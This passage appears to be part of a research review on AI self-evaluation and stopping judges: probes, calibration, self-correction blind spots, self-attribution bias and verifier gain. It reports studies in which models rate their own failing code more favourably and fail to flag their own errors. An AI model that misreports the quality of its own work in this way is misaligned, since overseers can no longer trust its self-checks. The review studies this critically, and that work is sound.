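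A probe may also detect whether the model believes an answer is correct, rather than whether it is correct. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) tested this on four ordinary chat models with up to 14 billion parameters. Lu sampled several answers to each question, kept one correct and one incorrect answer, and asked the model whether each was right. The informative cases were correct answers that the model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. A probe that detects correctness should score the rejected correct answers higher, while one that detects belief should score the endorsed wrong answers higher.

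Lu trained a linear probe to predict correctness on either mathematics problems or questions about film actors, then tested it on the other subject. In all eight tests, the probe tended to rank wrong answers that the model had endorsed above correct answers that the model had rejected (AUROC 0.57 to 0.87 for this reversed order). Lu also separated the part of the signal associated with the model's judgement from the part associated with correctness. In the new subject, the judgement part still predicted the model's judgements (0.57 to 0.93), but the correctness part did worse than guessing (0.17 to 0.44).

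Lu selected these cases because a model's belief differed from the truth, so they don't show how often that happens. When belief and truth agree, a probe for belief also works as a probe for correctness. But it is most important for a stopping judge to catch confident mistakes, and a probe for belief would accept them. This concern is greatest for probes used on a new kind of task. It is less certain that the concern applies to reasoning models, which Lu did not test.

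### When the answer settles

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when a model's final answer becomes predictable, whether or not it is correct. They trained probes to predict which option DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B would end up choosing on multiple-choice questions. Linear probes on a single token did little better than chance, so they used probes that combine information from many tokens. They also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether the partial trace indicated an answer.

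On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly general-knowledge questions, the probes could predict the final answer far earlier than Gemini could. On GPQA Diamond, which needs more reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's probe and Gemini improved at almost the same rate. Ending traces when the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy, although the probe was trained only on MMLU questions.

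Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions performative, because the model keeps deliberating in writing after it has settled on an answer. The gap between the probe and Gemini partly reflects Gemini's instructions, which allowed it to say that the trace was not yet sufficient and discouraged it from solving the question itself. Still, an external judge that only reads the trace can miss evidence in the activations. Some of the deliberation was more than performance, since backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost entirely in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted substantially.

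A probe that predicts a model's final answer can be useful for deciding when to stop a reasoning trace, even when more reasoning wouldn't change a wrong answer, but it doesn't give users a way to judge whether to trust that answer.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that models can recognise when to stop but that ordinary sampling hides this ability. Their search method extends several possible traces at once and keeps those with the highest average log-probability per token. On 100 MATH-500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached 92% accuracy with responses averaging 2,609 tokens, compared with 84% and 3,419 tokens for random sampling. When the search considered only the probability of the newest token, responses shrank to 2,129 tokens but accuracy fell to 79%.

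In the traces that the better search kept, the end-of-thinking token ranked first among the candidates when it appeared. Its probability could still be fairly low, so ordinary sampling might easily have missed it. The results show that the model gives high overall probability to some short, correct solutions, but not that it can recognise a sufficient trace without alternatives to compare. The response lengths also leave out the tokens spent on discarded alternatives.

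### The circuit that closes the trace

In July 2026, a researcher traced how Qwen3-1.7B stops reasoning on its own to a small group of its components. The researcher first forced the model to answer at different points in its GSM8K reasoning traces and found the earliest point after which the answer was correct and stayed correct. The median was about 30% of the way through the trace. Accuracy collapsed when the model's reasoning was replaced with reasoning from an unrelated problem, so the model was not simply answering from the question.

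After that point, the score for the end-of-thinking token stayed low until the model wrote its final answer sentence, then jumped. Layer 27 of 28 supplied about 40% of the token's score, and eight components together supplied 71%.

To test what triggers the jump, the researcher inserted sentences into unfinished traces and checked whether the end-of-thinking token became the most likely next token.

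| Inserted text | Traces that would close |
|---|---|
| The model's own correct answer, after the answer had settled | 94% |
| The same sentence with a different number | 8% |
| The model's own correct answer, before the answer had settled | 16% |
| The answer to a different problem | 19% |
| Text with no answer | 0% |

Two further interventions support the causal claim. Disabling the four most important components at sentence ends left the model unable to stop, though its reasoning stayed coherent. Copying the internal state from the real stopping point to an earlier sentence boundary made the model stop there in about 99% of cases. The same kind of circuit appeared in Qwen3-8B and Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

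The researcher concluded that the circuit checks whether a stated answer matches one the model has already computed, not whether the reasoning is sufficient. A model can therefore overthink only because it hasn't written its answer down yet. This may explain why the end-of-thinking token was a useful signal in DEER-2, where the program first made the model state a trial answer.

The experiment doesn't show what the circuit compares the answer with. After the answer has settled, the number may already appear in the trace, so the circuit could be matching text rather than a hidden result. Either way, it checks for agreement, so a model that has settled on a wrong answer might end its trace just as readily.

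### Stated confidence and longer reasoning

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether reasoning improves stated confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The tables give identical figures for two of the models, QwQ and Qwen3, probably because of a copying error, so fewer than 36 of the comparisons may be independent.

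Better calibration did not always make the ratings much better at separating right from wrong answers. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, an ordinary Qwen2.5 model had a calibration error of 0.129 and an AUROC of 0.769. The DeepSeek reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 had a much lower error, 0.042, but nearly the same AUROC, 0.782. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the reasoning models' AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.59, little better than guessing.

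Yoon and colleagues also edited that DeepSeek model's traces and asked it to answer and rate its confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA.

| Trace | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without explicit reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
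| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Exploring alternatives mattered much more than reasoning about confidence. Removing the hedging phrases made the model overconfident, but its confidence ratings became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A stopping rule could therefore do better with the less calibrated ratings if its threshold were adjusted.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested four reasoning models available in early 2025 and found that stated confidence was often above 85% even when the answer was wrong. They then raised the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and calibration error fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly, and calibration error rose more than accuracy did.

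Mei and colleagues' claim that models become more overconfident relies partly on questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. On these questions, calibration error rose by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude. Accuracy on them is zero by definition, so the calibration error is just the average stated confidence, and any rise in confidence increases it. Higher confidence in wrong answers is a real problem for someone relying on one of them, but it doesn't show that the ratings became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because confidence in correct answers may have risen as well.

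The studies also differed in design. Yoon and colleagues compared models with and without extended reasoning and tracked confidence through a trace, on factual questions where accuracy changed little, while Mei and colleagues varied how much a model reasoned. When Yoon and colleagues forced longer reasoning by adding "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve, which fits Mei and colleagues' results. Reasoning seems to help when the model considers real alternatives, which extra tokens alone do not guarantee. Because confidence ratings tended to improve as the reasoning progressed, a rating given during reasoning is likely to be least reliable early in the trace, where stopping would save the most computation.

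Mei and colleagues also gave the finished trace to a new session of the same model and asked for another rating. With a neutral request, average calibration became slightly worse. When they told the model to look for flaws, average calibration improved. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, but Claude became more overconfident. The instructions appear to have mattered more than the new session.

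### From internal signal to stated rating

A model's stated confidence can draw on an evaluation it made before it reached the request for a rating. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B on short factual answers. When they pushed the model's hidden state at the line break just after an answer towards high or low confidence, the later rating moved in the same direction. The same change one token later had no effect. When they replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a low-confidence answer, the rating fell even though the question and answer stayed the same.

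This internal signal explained much of the variation in the ratings that token probabilities left unexplained. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than token probabilities, which fits the weak correlation Kim and colleagues found between the two.

Even so, a model's stated confidence may leave out much of the information available in its activations. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes probes with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence performed close to chance, and calls this a readout failure. A probe reads the activations directly and learns from answers already marked right or wrong. A model giving a verdict in its own output has to turn the same activations into a word or number, usually without such training. A successful probe therefore shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the model will report it when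 asked.

The timing of the request may also matter. In Gemma, the confidence signal formed just after an answer, and the circuit in Qwen3-1.7B also responded to a stated answer. A model asked in the middle of a derivation may have no such signal to use. If so, in-stream ratings should be better just after an intermediate answer than elsewhere in the trace. Researchers could test this by changing only the position of the request.

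Even so, a model that judges its own reasoning as it generates it has no private memory of that reasoning, because another copy of the model given exactly the same text would compute the same hidden states. An external judge has different weights, so we still need to ask what it loses by not being the generator.

### Predicting one's own errors

Privileged access means a model can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks. To test for it, researchers train two models on the same record of one model's behaviour, then compare their predictions. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Generalized Correctness Models*, using Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions.

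When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both its own answers and Llama's, probably because it knew more of the correct answers. When they saw only the questions, the two models were about equally good at predicting each other's success and their own. The model that generated the answers had no advantage in either test.

After Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including its own, it predicted its own correctness better than after training on its own record alone (AUROC 0.867 against 0.835). It also judged Llama3-70B's answers much better than Llama did (0.849 against 0.584), although Llama had no training for the task in that comparison. Its judgment transferred better to new models than to new kinds of questions. On TriviaQA, it ranked answers well but needed recalibration on a small sample.

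These tests may hide a small advantage. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so a probe on one model can predict another's errors just by recognising difficult questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at questions that one model answered correctly and another did not. They trained probes on several models' hidden states, recorded after each model had read only the question, to predict whether a particular model would answer correctly.

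Across all questions, probes of a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage over outside probes. On questions where the models differed, they had a small advantage for factual recall, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect AUROC, but none for mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success at recall depends on what a particular model has stored, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem can also be detected using other models.

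Evidence about other kinds of self-knowledge is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour help predict it better than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models trained to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers did no better than another model trained on the same data. Even when a model predicts its own behaviour correctly, it may not be judging its own reasoning. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that a model could internally work out the response it would give and then read from it the property it was asked to predict.

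For mathematics, then, there is little evidence that an external judge loses useful information because its weights differ from the model's. The evidence is less direct for stopping, because Ashuach and colleagues tested predictions made before reasoning began and Xiao and colleagues tested finished answers, while a judge deciding when to stop sees an unfinished trace.

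## Experiments that change only whose work the text appears to be

A model may judge the same text differently depending on where it appears in the conversation. Comparing DTSR's two prompts could not settle this, because they also differed in wording and instructions. A cleaner experiment moves the text and changes nothing else. This is possible with chat models because their chat template, the formatting around each message, labels all text as coming from the user, the assistant (the model itself), a tool or the system. Experimenters can put any text under the assistant label, and the model then continues from it as if it were its own earlier output.

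### The same error in two positions

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) showed models identical errors in two positions. In the external condition, the user's message contains a question followed by a wrong answer. In the internal condition, the user's message contains only the question, and the wrong answer is placed at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In one example, the wrong answer to 1 + 1 was 3. The model corrected it to 2 when it came from the user, but ended its turn without adding anything when the 3 was already in its own reply.

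Tsui tested 14 open models on three sets of errors. The simplest consists of 286 trivial questions with wrong answers. For the second, GPT-4.1 planted a reasoning error in each of 1,313 solutions to school mathematics problems. The third contains 448 harder problems with genuine mistakes from a language model's solutions. A model succeeds if it ends with the correct answer, and the self-correction blind spot compares its success in the two positions:

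blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's own turn) / P(correct | same error in the user's message)

The division adjusts for errors the model cannot fix in either position. A blind spot of 0 means position makes no difference, and 1 means the model never fixes errors that appear in its own turn. The table gives the average success rates, including a variant in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

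| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

On school mathematics, these averages give a blind spot of 1 − 0.183/0.881, or 79%. The average blind spot over all models and sets was 64.5%, so for every 100 errors that a typical model corrected in a user's message, it corrected about 35 in its own turn. The models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4%.

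Ability cannot explain the gap, but something other than authorship could. In the external condition the model starts a new reply, whereas in the internal one it has to contradict a reply already under way. Tsui notes that the design cannot separate the two explanations and therefore attributes the effect to "conversational role" rather than authorship. A model can also succeed in the external condition by solving the problem again without noticing the user's mistake.

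All 14 models were ordinary chat models or reasoning models with their reasoning turned off. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected slightly more errors in their own turn than in the user's. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-14B corrected 11.7% of the errors in its own turn without reasoning and 84.3% with it. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues had earlier found that their reasoning model nearly always recovered from a false sentence inserted into its trace. The 64.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about the models for which people design stopping rules.

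### The models' own errors

Tsui also collected errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own errors in a user message. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors.

| Model | Own mathematics errors (ProcessBench) | Own factual errors (RewardBench 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 6.1% of 198 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.4% of 172 | 5.3% of 76 |
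| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9% of 274 | 10.8% of 130 |

The lowest figure, 4.3%, is for 138 further mathematics errors by Llama-3.1-8B. By comparison, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5% of the planted school mathematics errors in a user's message. Some of the difference is due to harder problems, since ProcessBench includes olympiad questions. Without its two hardest sources, the rates were still only 10.5% to 12.5%.

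The blind-spot formula is uninformative here because Tsui selected errors that the models had failed to correct. The success rate in the model's own turn is therefore zero by definition, and the formula always gives 1. The experiment does show that a model had the knowledge to correct at least 4% to 11% of these errors. Tsui calls this a lower bound because a model may also fail to use its knowledge in the external condition.

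For someone choosing between judges, though, the low rate matters as much as the 64.5%. Moving these errors to a user's message left about nine in ten uncorrected. A planted error is often one the model would not have made, so the model can recognise it when prompted to look. The model's own errors tend to come from what it doesn't know or consistently gets wrong, and moving them to a user's message doesn't give it the knowledge it lacks.

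### What removes the blind spot

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot on planted errors by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" helped less. Because every item in the benchmark contains an error, these results do not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", while the median examples in two large collections of reasoning traces contained 30 and 170. Ordinary models are therefore trained on few examples of a writer revising earlier text.

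To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short traces that contained corrections. Its average blind spot fell by 76.0%, although more than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics. Its success at correcting errors in its own turn rose from 13.6% to 61.9% on the trivial questions and from 1.9% to 36.3% on school mathematics. Part of the reduction in the blind spot occurred because the model became worse at correcting the user's errors on these two sets, by 12 and 10 percentage points, which improves the ratio in the formula. The gains in the model's own turn were much larger than these losses, so most of the improvement is real.

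The model's hidden states also differ depending on whether an error is in its own turn or in a user's message. Tsui averaged this difference, then subtracted it while Llama-3.1-8B processed an error in its own turn. On school mathematics, success rose from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, still well below the 65.2% for errors in a user's message. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the hidden state in this direction, so it seems to work differently, perhaps because text that follows "Wait" usually reconsiders what came before.

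### A proposed mathematical explanation

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offered a formal theory of the blind spot. They describe how a small disturbance in a model's hidden state changes the state at the next step, and multiply these step-by-step effects into one matrix. The spectral radius of this matrix, ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Repeated application of the matrix makes every disturbance die away if ρ is below 1, but not if ρ is 1 or more. Petrova and Vejsiu state that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1. They also state that a marker such as "Wait" restores correction if and only if its relative effect on the hidden state, κ, exceeds

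(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

These two results are inconsistent. Where the theory predicts a blind spot, the threshold is zero or negative, so a marker with any effect should remove it. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous there. To explain why "Wait" works, they use ρ = 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026, well below their estimate of 0.243 for κ. But at that value of ρ, their theory predicts no blind spot for "Wait" to remove.

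The theory also misdescribes the experiment by treating the external error as text and the internal error as a disturbance in the hidden state, when Tsui presented both as text. Petrova and Vejsiu also conclude that self-correction requires reinforcement learning. But their proof covers only supervised training on error-free examples, and Tsui removed most of the blind spot with supervised training on traces that included corrections. Petrova and Vejsiu do report that ρ was higher in models with large blind spots, at 1.31 for a Llama model compared with 0.74 for QwQ-32B. The correlation could be useful, but it does not show that their explanation is sound.

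### Pointing out an error and getting the answer right

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) separated some of the changes that Tsui's design makes at once. They planted a wrong intermediate claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own thinking and then told the model to audit its reasoning. In other versions, they also repeated the claim verbatim as a user's message, a calculator's output or a stored memory. A judge model checked whether the response explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

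The experiments covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In ten of the combinations, at least one external label significantly increased how often the model pointed out the error, and the best label added 23 to 93 percentage points. The experiments used problems on which the model had failed to correct itself without an instruction, so these gains are larger than they would be on a random sample.

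Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues ran controls with Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics.

| How the wrong claim appears | Responses that point it out |
|---|---|
| Only in the model's thinking | 16.7% |
| Repeated in plain brackets | 33.3% |
| Repeated after the word "NOTE" | 36.7% |
| Repeated inside neutral tags | 40.0% |
| Repeated as a stored memory | 70.0% |

Setting the claim apart accounted for up to 23 points of the gain, and presenting it as a memory from the system added another 30. Repeating it within the model's own thinking added only 6.7 points, which could be due to chance. General warnings that earlier thoughts might contain errors did not help, and two of the three lowered the rate to 3.3% or less.

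None of this significantly changed the accuracy of the final answers. The model often recalculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one when the claim appeared only in its own thinking. In Tsui's experiment, the model's turn already contained a complete wrong solution, so ignoring the error meant giving the wrong answer. The effect of position on accuracy thus depends on whether the model still has work to do. Position may matter more for a judge that must state a verdict than for a model that continues reasoning.

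The reasoning models in this experiment again had less room to improve. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1 pointed out the error every time, wherever it appeared. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 76.7% of cases when the error was only in its own thinking, and no label improved this significantly. Qwen3-30B with reasoning gained 30 points from the memory label, but the other labels made no significant difference. Chen and colleagues knew which claim to repeat because they had planted it, whereas a judge in real use would first have to find the error.

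### Rating code that the model has just written

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) included both good and bad work, so it could show whether a judge separates the two, which experiments containing only errors cannot. Models wrote patches for software problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, taken from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. The benchmark's tests determined whether each patch worked. The model that wrote the patch also rated its correctness, in one of three positions.

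| Position of the rating | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new context, with the patch in the user's message | 0.99 |
| In a later turn of the same conversation | 0.92 |
| In the same turn as the patch | 0.89 |

When rating patches in the same turn, the model scored a failing patch above a working one about 11% of the time, compared with 1% in a new context, counting ties as half. Khullar and colleagues use the term "self-attribution bias" for a model's tendency to rate the same work more favourably in its own turn. The bias raised ratings noticeably for failing patches but only a little for working ones. A higher threshold cannot correct this uneven bias, so using a separate prompt for the rating would be worthwhile.

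It is unclear which model was the judge. The main text names Claude Sonnet 4, but the caption to the plot of these ratings describes GPT-5 rating its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. The caption is probably right, because it also states that GPT-5 wrote all the patches in the plot. Either way, the table compares one model's ratings of its own work in three positions, so the main finding stands.

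The uncertainty affects a second comparison more seriously. When another model wrote the patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even if the patch appeared in the judge's own turn. This suggests that the assistant label alone does not cause the bias and that the judge must also have written the patch. But if the caption is right, the comparison changes the judge as well as the author. A broader test avoids this problem by having ten models rate their own patches and one another's, both in a new context and in a later turn. Ratings rose from the new context to the later turn mainly when a model rated its own patch. Because the rise is between two ratings of the same patch, it differs from a preference for one's own answers over others'.

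Telling a judge who wrote the code had little effect on its ratings. In a new context, Khullar and colleagues described a patch as the judge's own work, as another model's work or without naming an author. For a given judge, the average scores usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. If a belief about authorship caused the leniency, the label should have caused it too. They also varied Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget, and more reasoning did not reliably help. Both tests used ratings of how risky the code was, so they are only indirect evidence about ratings of correctness.

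The effect seems to occur only when text the model generated appears in the model's own turn. This may explain why Tsui found almost no blind spot in reasoning models, while Khullar and colleagues found that self-attribution bias persists in them. Tsui inserted errors that the model had not written. A reasoning model may evaluate such text critically even when it is presented as the model's own, but be lenient towards text it did generate.

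Testing a self-check on stored examples can overstate how well it works. Judging is on-policy when the model has just generated the text itself and off-policy when the text comes from elsewhere, so the stored examples that developers often use make the test off-policy. In this experiment, such a test would have given an AUROC of 0.99 for a same-turn check that achieved only 0.89 in use.

This bias does not explain why DTSR's in-stream version stopped later than its separate check, because leniency would have made it stop earlier. Khullar and colleagues' models rated whether finished patches were correct, while DTSR's model rated whether unfinished traces were sufficient, so the two kinds of rating may fail in different ways.

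### A fresh session for reviewing

A reader of the forum post *Self-Attribution Bias* asked how much of the effect came from the process that produced the rated content. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) bears on this question because it varied how much of that history the reviewer received. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each artifact then received five planted errors, 150 in total. The same model reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions.

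Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high. The averages below come from the revised version of the study.

| Review | What the reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The artifact | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
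| Single self-review | The full production history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Repeated self-review | The full history and a first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The first version of the study concluded that a fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later re-examined the records and withdrew the claim that a fresh session clearly beats a single self-review. One reason is that the original tests used only the first of the three runs. In that run, the fresh session had an F1 of 37.2% and the single self-review 25.7%. In the second run, the fresh session scored lower, with 25.0% against 28.6%. The first version also stated that the ranking held in every run, but the fresh session came top only in the first run.

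The other reason concerns the third run of the single self-review. Song found that 92% of its descriptions of errors appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Without the model's raw output, nobody could confirm that these descriptions came from a review, so Song excluded the run. Its F1 was 19.4%, and excluding it raised the self-review average from 24.5% to 27.1%. This also raised the p-value for the difference between the fresh session and the single self-review from 0.043 to 0.26, so chance could easily have produced the difference. The raw output of the other runs is also missing, so they are unverified too.

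The fresh session kept its advantage over the repeated self-review (p = 0.004). Song concludes that someone who wants a second review should run it in a new session. But the self-reviews were in Korean and the fresh reviews in English, which weakens the evidence in a way the p-value doesn't reflect. The model may review better in English, but the program that matched findings to planted errors looked for shared keywords in Korean descriptions, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit. The language difference could therefore have increased or reduced the measured advantage.

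The comparison with a single self-review is also more relevant to the question of position, because both conditions involve one review and differ mainly in whether the reviewer sees the production history. The repeated self-review adds an earlier review to the context, which could itself distract or anchor the model. A fresh session did not always help. When the reviewer also received the original request, its F1 was lower than the single self-review's, though Song did not test this difference.

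Even in the self-review, the model may not have been reviewing its own work in Khullar and colleagues' sense. Song ran each review in an independent session, so the reviewer presumably received the production history as supplied text. The errors also came from a separate step after the model had written the artifacts. If a model is lenient only toward text it has just generated, this design would largely miss that leniency.

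### Planted errors, natural errors and unfinished traces

An experimenter who plants an error knows where it is and can put the same error in several positions. A difference in detection between positions then shows that a model can recognise an error it misses elsewhere. Planted errors cannot show how often a model makes such errors or how many of its own it would catch. They can also distort the score. Song's study counted only the planted errors, so a genuine mistake that Claude had made while writing the artifact was scored as a false alarm when a reviewer found it.

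The clearest comparison of planted and natural errors also uses unfinished reasoning. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication problems and four-by-four sudokus. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. To test a model, they cut a solution immediately after its first error and let the model continue. The natural errors came from a copy of the model trained only on correct solutions.

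On sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, gemma-3's recognition rate fell from 83% for planted errors to 20% for natural ones. Qwen2.5 did better on multiplication, recognising all the planted errors and 78% of the natural ones, but the share it also corrected fell from 99% to 40%. When it failed to correct a natural error in multiplication, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time.

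The method of planting errors could reproduce the ones the models made naturally. Wu and colleagues took 100 natural multiplication errors from each model and generated 10,000 planted candidates for the same step. In at least 95% of cases, the candidates included the exact natural error. The models had therefore trained on the right kinds of mistakes but still missed them where they arose naturally. A likely reason is that a planted error stands out because it differs from what the model would have written, while a natural error is often the step to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the model accepts it on rereading.

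The size of the drop may not carry over to large reasoning models, because these were very small models on toy problems and their training may have taught them to recognize when an error had been planted. Stronger models could even find their own errors harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that the stronger model's remaining errors are "deeper" and harder to fix. A test with a fixed set of planted errors would not show this difference, because every model would face the same mistakes.

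Wu and colleagues tested correction only inside the unfinished solution, so their results do not show whether models would have caught more of the natural errors in a fresh prompt. Tsui did show models their own errors in a user's message, but those errors came from finished answers. Settling the question for stopping judges would require the matched comparison that DTSR lacked, run on a reasoning model's own traces cut at various points. Some of those traces would have to be sound, because otherwise a judge that became stricter about everything would seem to improve.

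The experiment would also need traces that are correct so far but stop too soon. A judge that decides when to stop must notice missing steps as well as wrong ones, and planted errors test only whether it notices wrong ones. Forcing the model to answer at each point where a trace is cut, as Jiang and colleagues did, would show whether it could already answer correctly from what it had written.

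## Comparing self-checks with checks by related and unrelated models

A fresh prompt does not give a model knowledge it lacks, but another model may not share its mistakes. To test whether this matters, researchers give finished answers to several judges, including the model that wrote them, and compare the verdicts.

Early results gave little reason to trust self-checks. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had models write several answers to each question and then choose the best. In 54 of 56 experiments, the chosen answers were not significantly better than answers picked at random from the same set. Choosing raised LLaMA-2 70B's score on GSM8K from 44.0% to 46.2%, but lowered the smallest LLaMA-2 model's score on TriviaQA from 37.1% to 20.2%. Some gains may have gone undetected, and the models tested predate reasoning models.

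### Verifier gain

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, with 37 open models and nine benchmarks. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Each judge checked answers from itself, from other models in its family and from models in other families. Every check used a separate prompt telling the judge that it was a teacher marking a student's answer, so even the self-checks had the benefit of a fresh prompt and did not name the model as the author.

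To compare the judges, Lu and colleagues used verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy without a judge. If a is the solver's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f its false positive rate, then

gain = at / (at + (1 − a)f) − a

Suppose a solver gets 700 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge accepts 95% of the right answers, or 665. With a false positive rate of 0.60, it also accepts 180 of the 300 wrong answers. Of the 845 accepted answers, 78.7% are correct, so the gain is about 0.09. With a false positive rate of 0.25, the judge accepts 75 wrong answers, so 89.9% of the accepted answers are correct and the gain is about 0.20.

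A judge's accuracy is a poor substitute for this measure. If a solver is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is 95% accurate but has a gain of zero.

Verifier gain also estimates how much a system would improve if the solver kept generating new answers until the judge accepted one. In tests of 144 solver-judge pairs, it predicted the actual improvement better when the solver had up to ten attempts than when it had up to three. But the estimate is exact only if all problems are equally hard. If a solver always solves the same 700 of 1,000 problems and never the other 300, new attempts cannot help, however good the judge is, though the judge can still flag wrong answers for the user.

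### What changes with the solver

Self-checks produced the smallest gains in the experiments of Lu and colleagues, and added almost nothing for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Checking answers from models in the same family produced slightly larger gains, and checking answers from other families produced the largest. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

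Lu and colleagues then measured how similar two models' solutions were, using a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The judge accepted more of the solver's wrong answers when the solutions were more similar, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. Lu and colleagues recommend choosing a judge that "thinks differently" from the solver.

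However, these results partly reflect differences between the solvers, because each judge checked its own answers in one condition and other models' answers in the others. A strong model has few errors of its own to catch, while many of the other models are weaker. The gain can therefore differ even if the judge treats all answers alike, as it does for the judge with a false positive rate of 0.25.

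| Solver's accuracy | Correct among accepted answers | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 71.7% | 0.32 |
| 70% | 89.9% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 0.07 |

The false positive rate does not depend on the solver's accuracy in this way, but it does depend on how obvious the errors are. A strong model's remaining errors tend to be harder to spot, so its self-check could have a higher false positive rate even without bias.

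*Verification Mirage* (2026) addresses this problem in a study of questions about medical images. It tests whether six judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own, even after adjustment for how lenient each judge was, which model made the error, and which question and dataset it came from. This is better evidence that a judge's relation to the solver matters, at least for medical images.

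Models may also favour outputs from related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that judges built on Qwen models favoured one another's outputs in nine of 12 pairings.

### Models that already check their work

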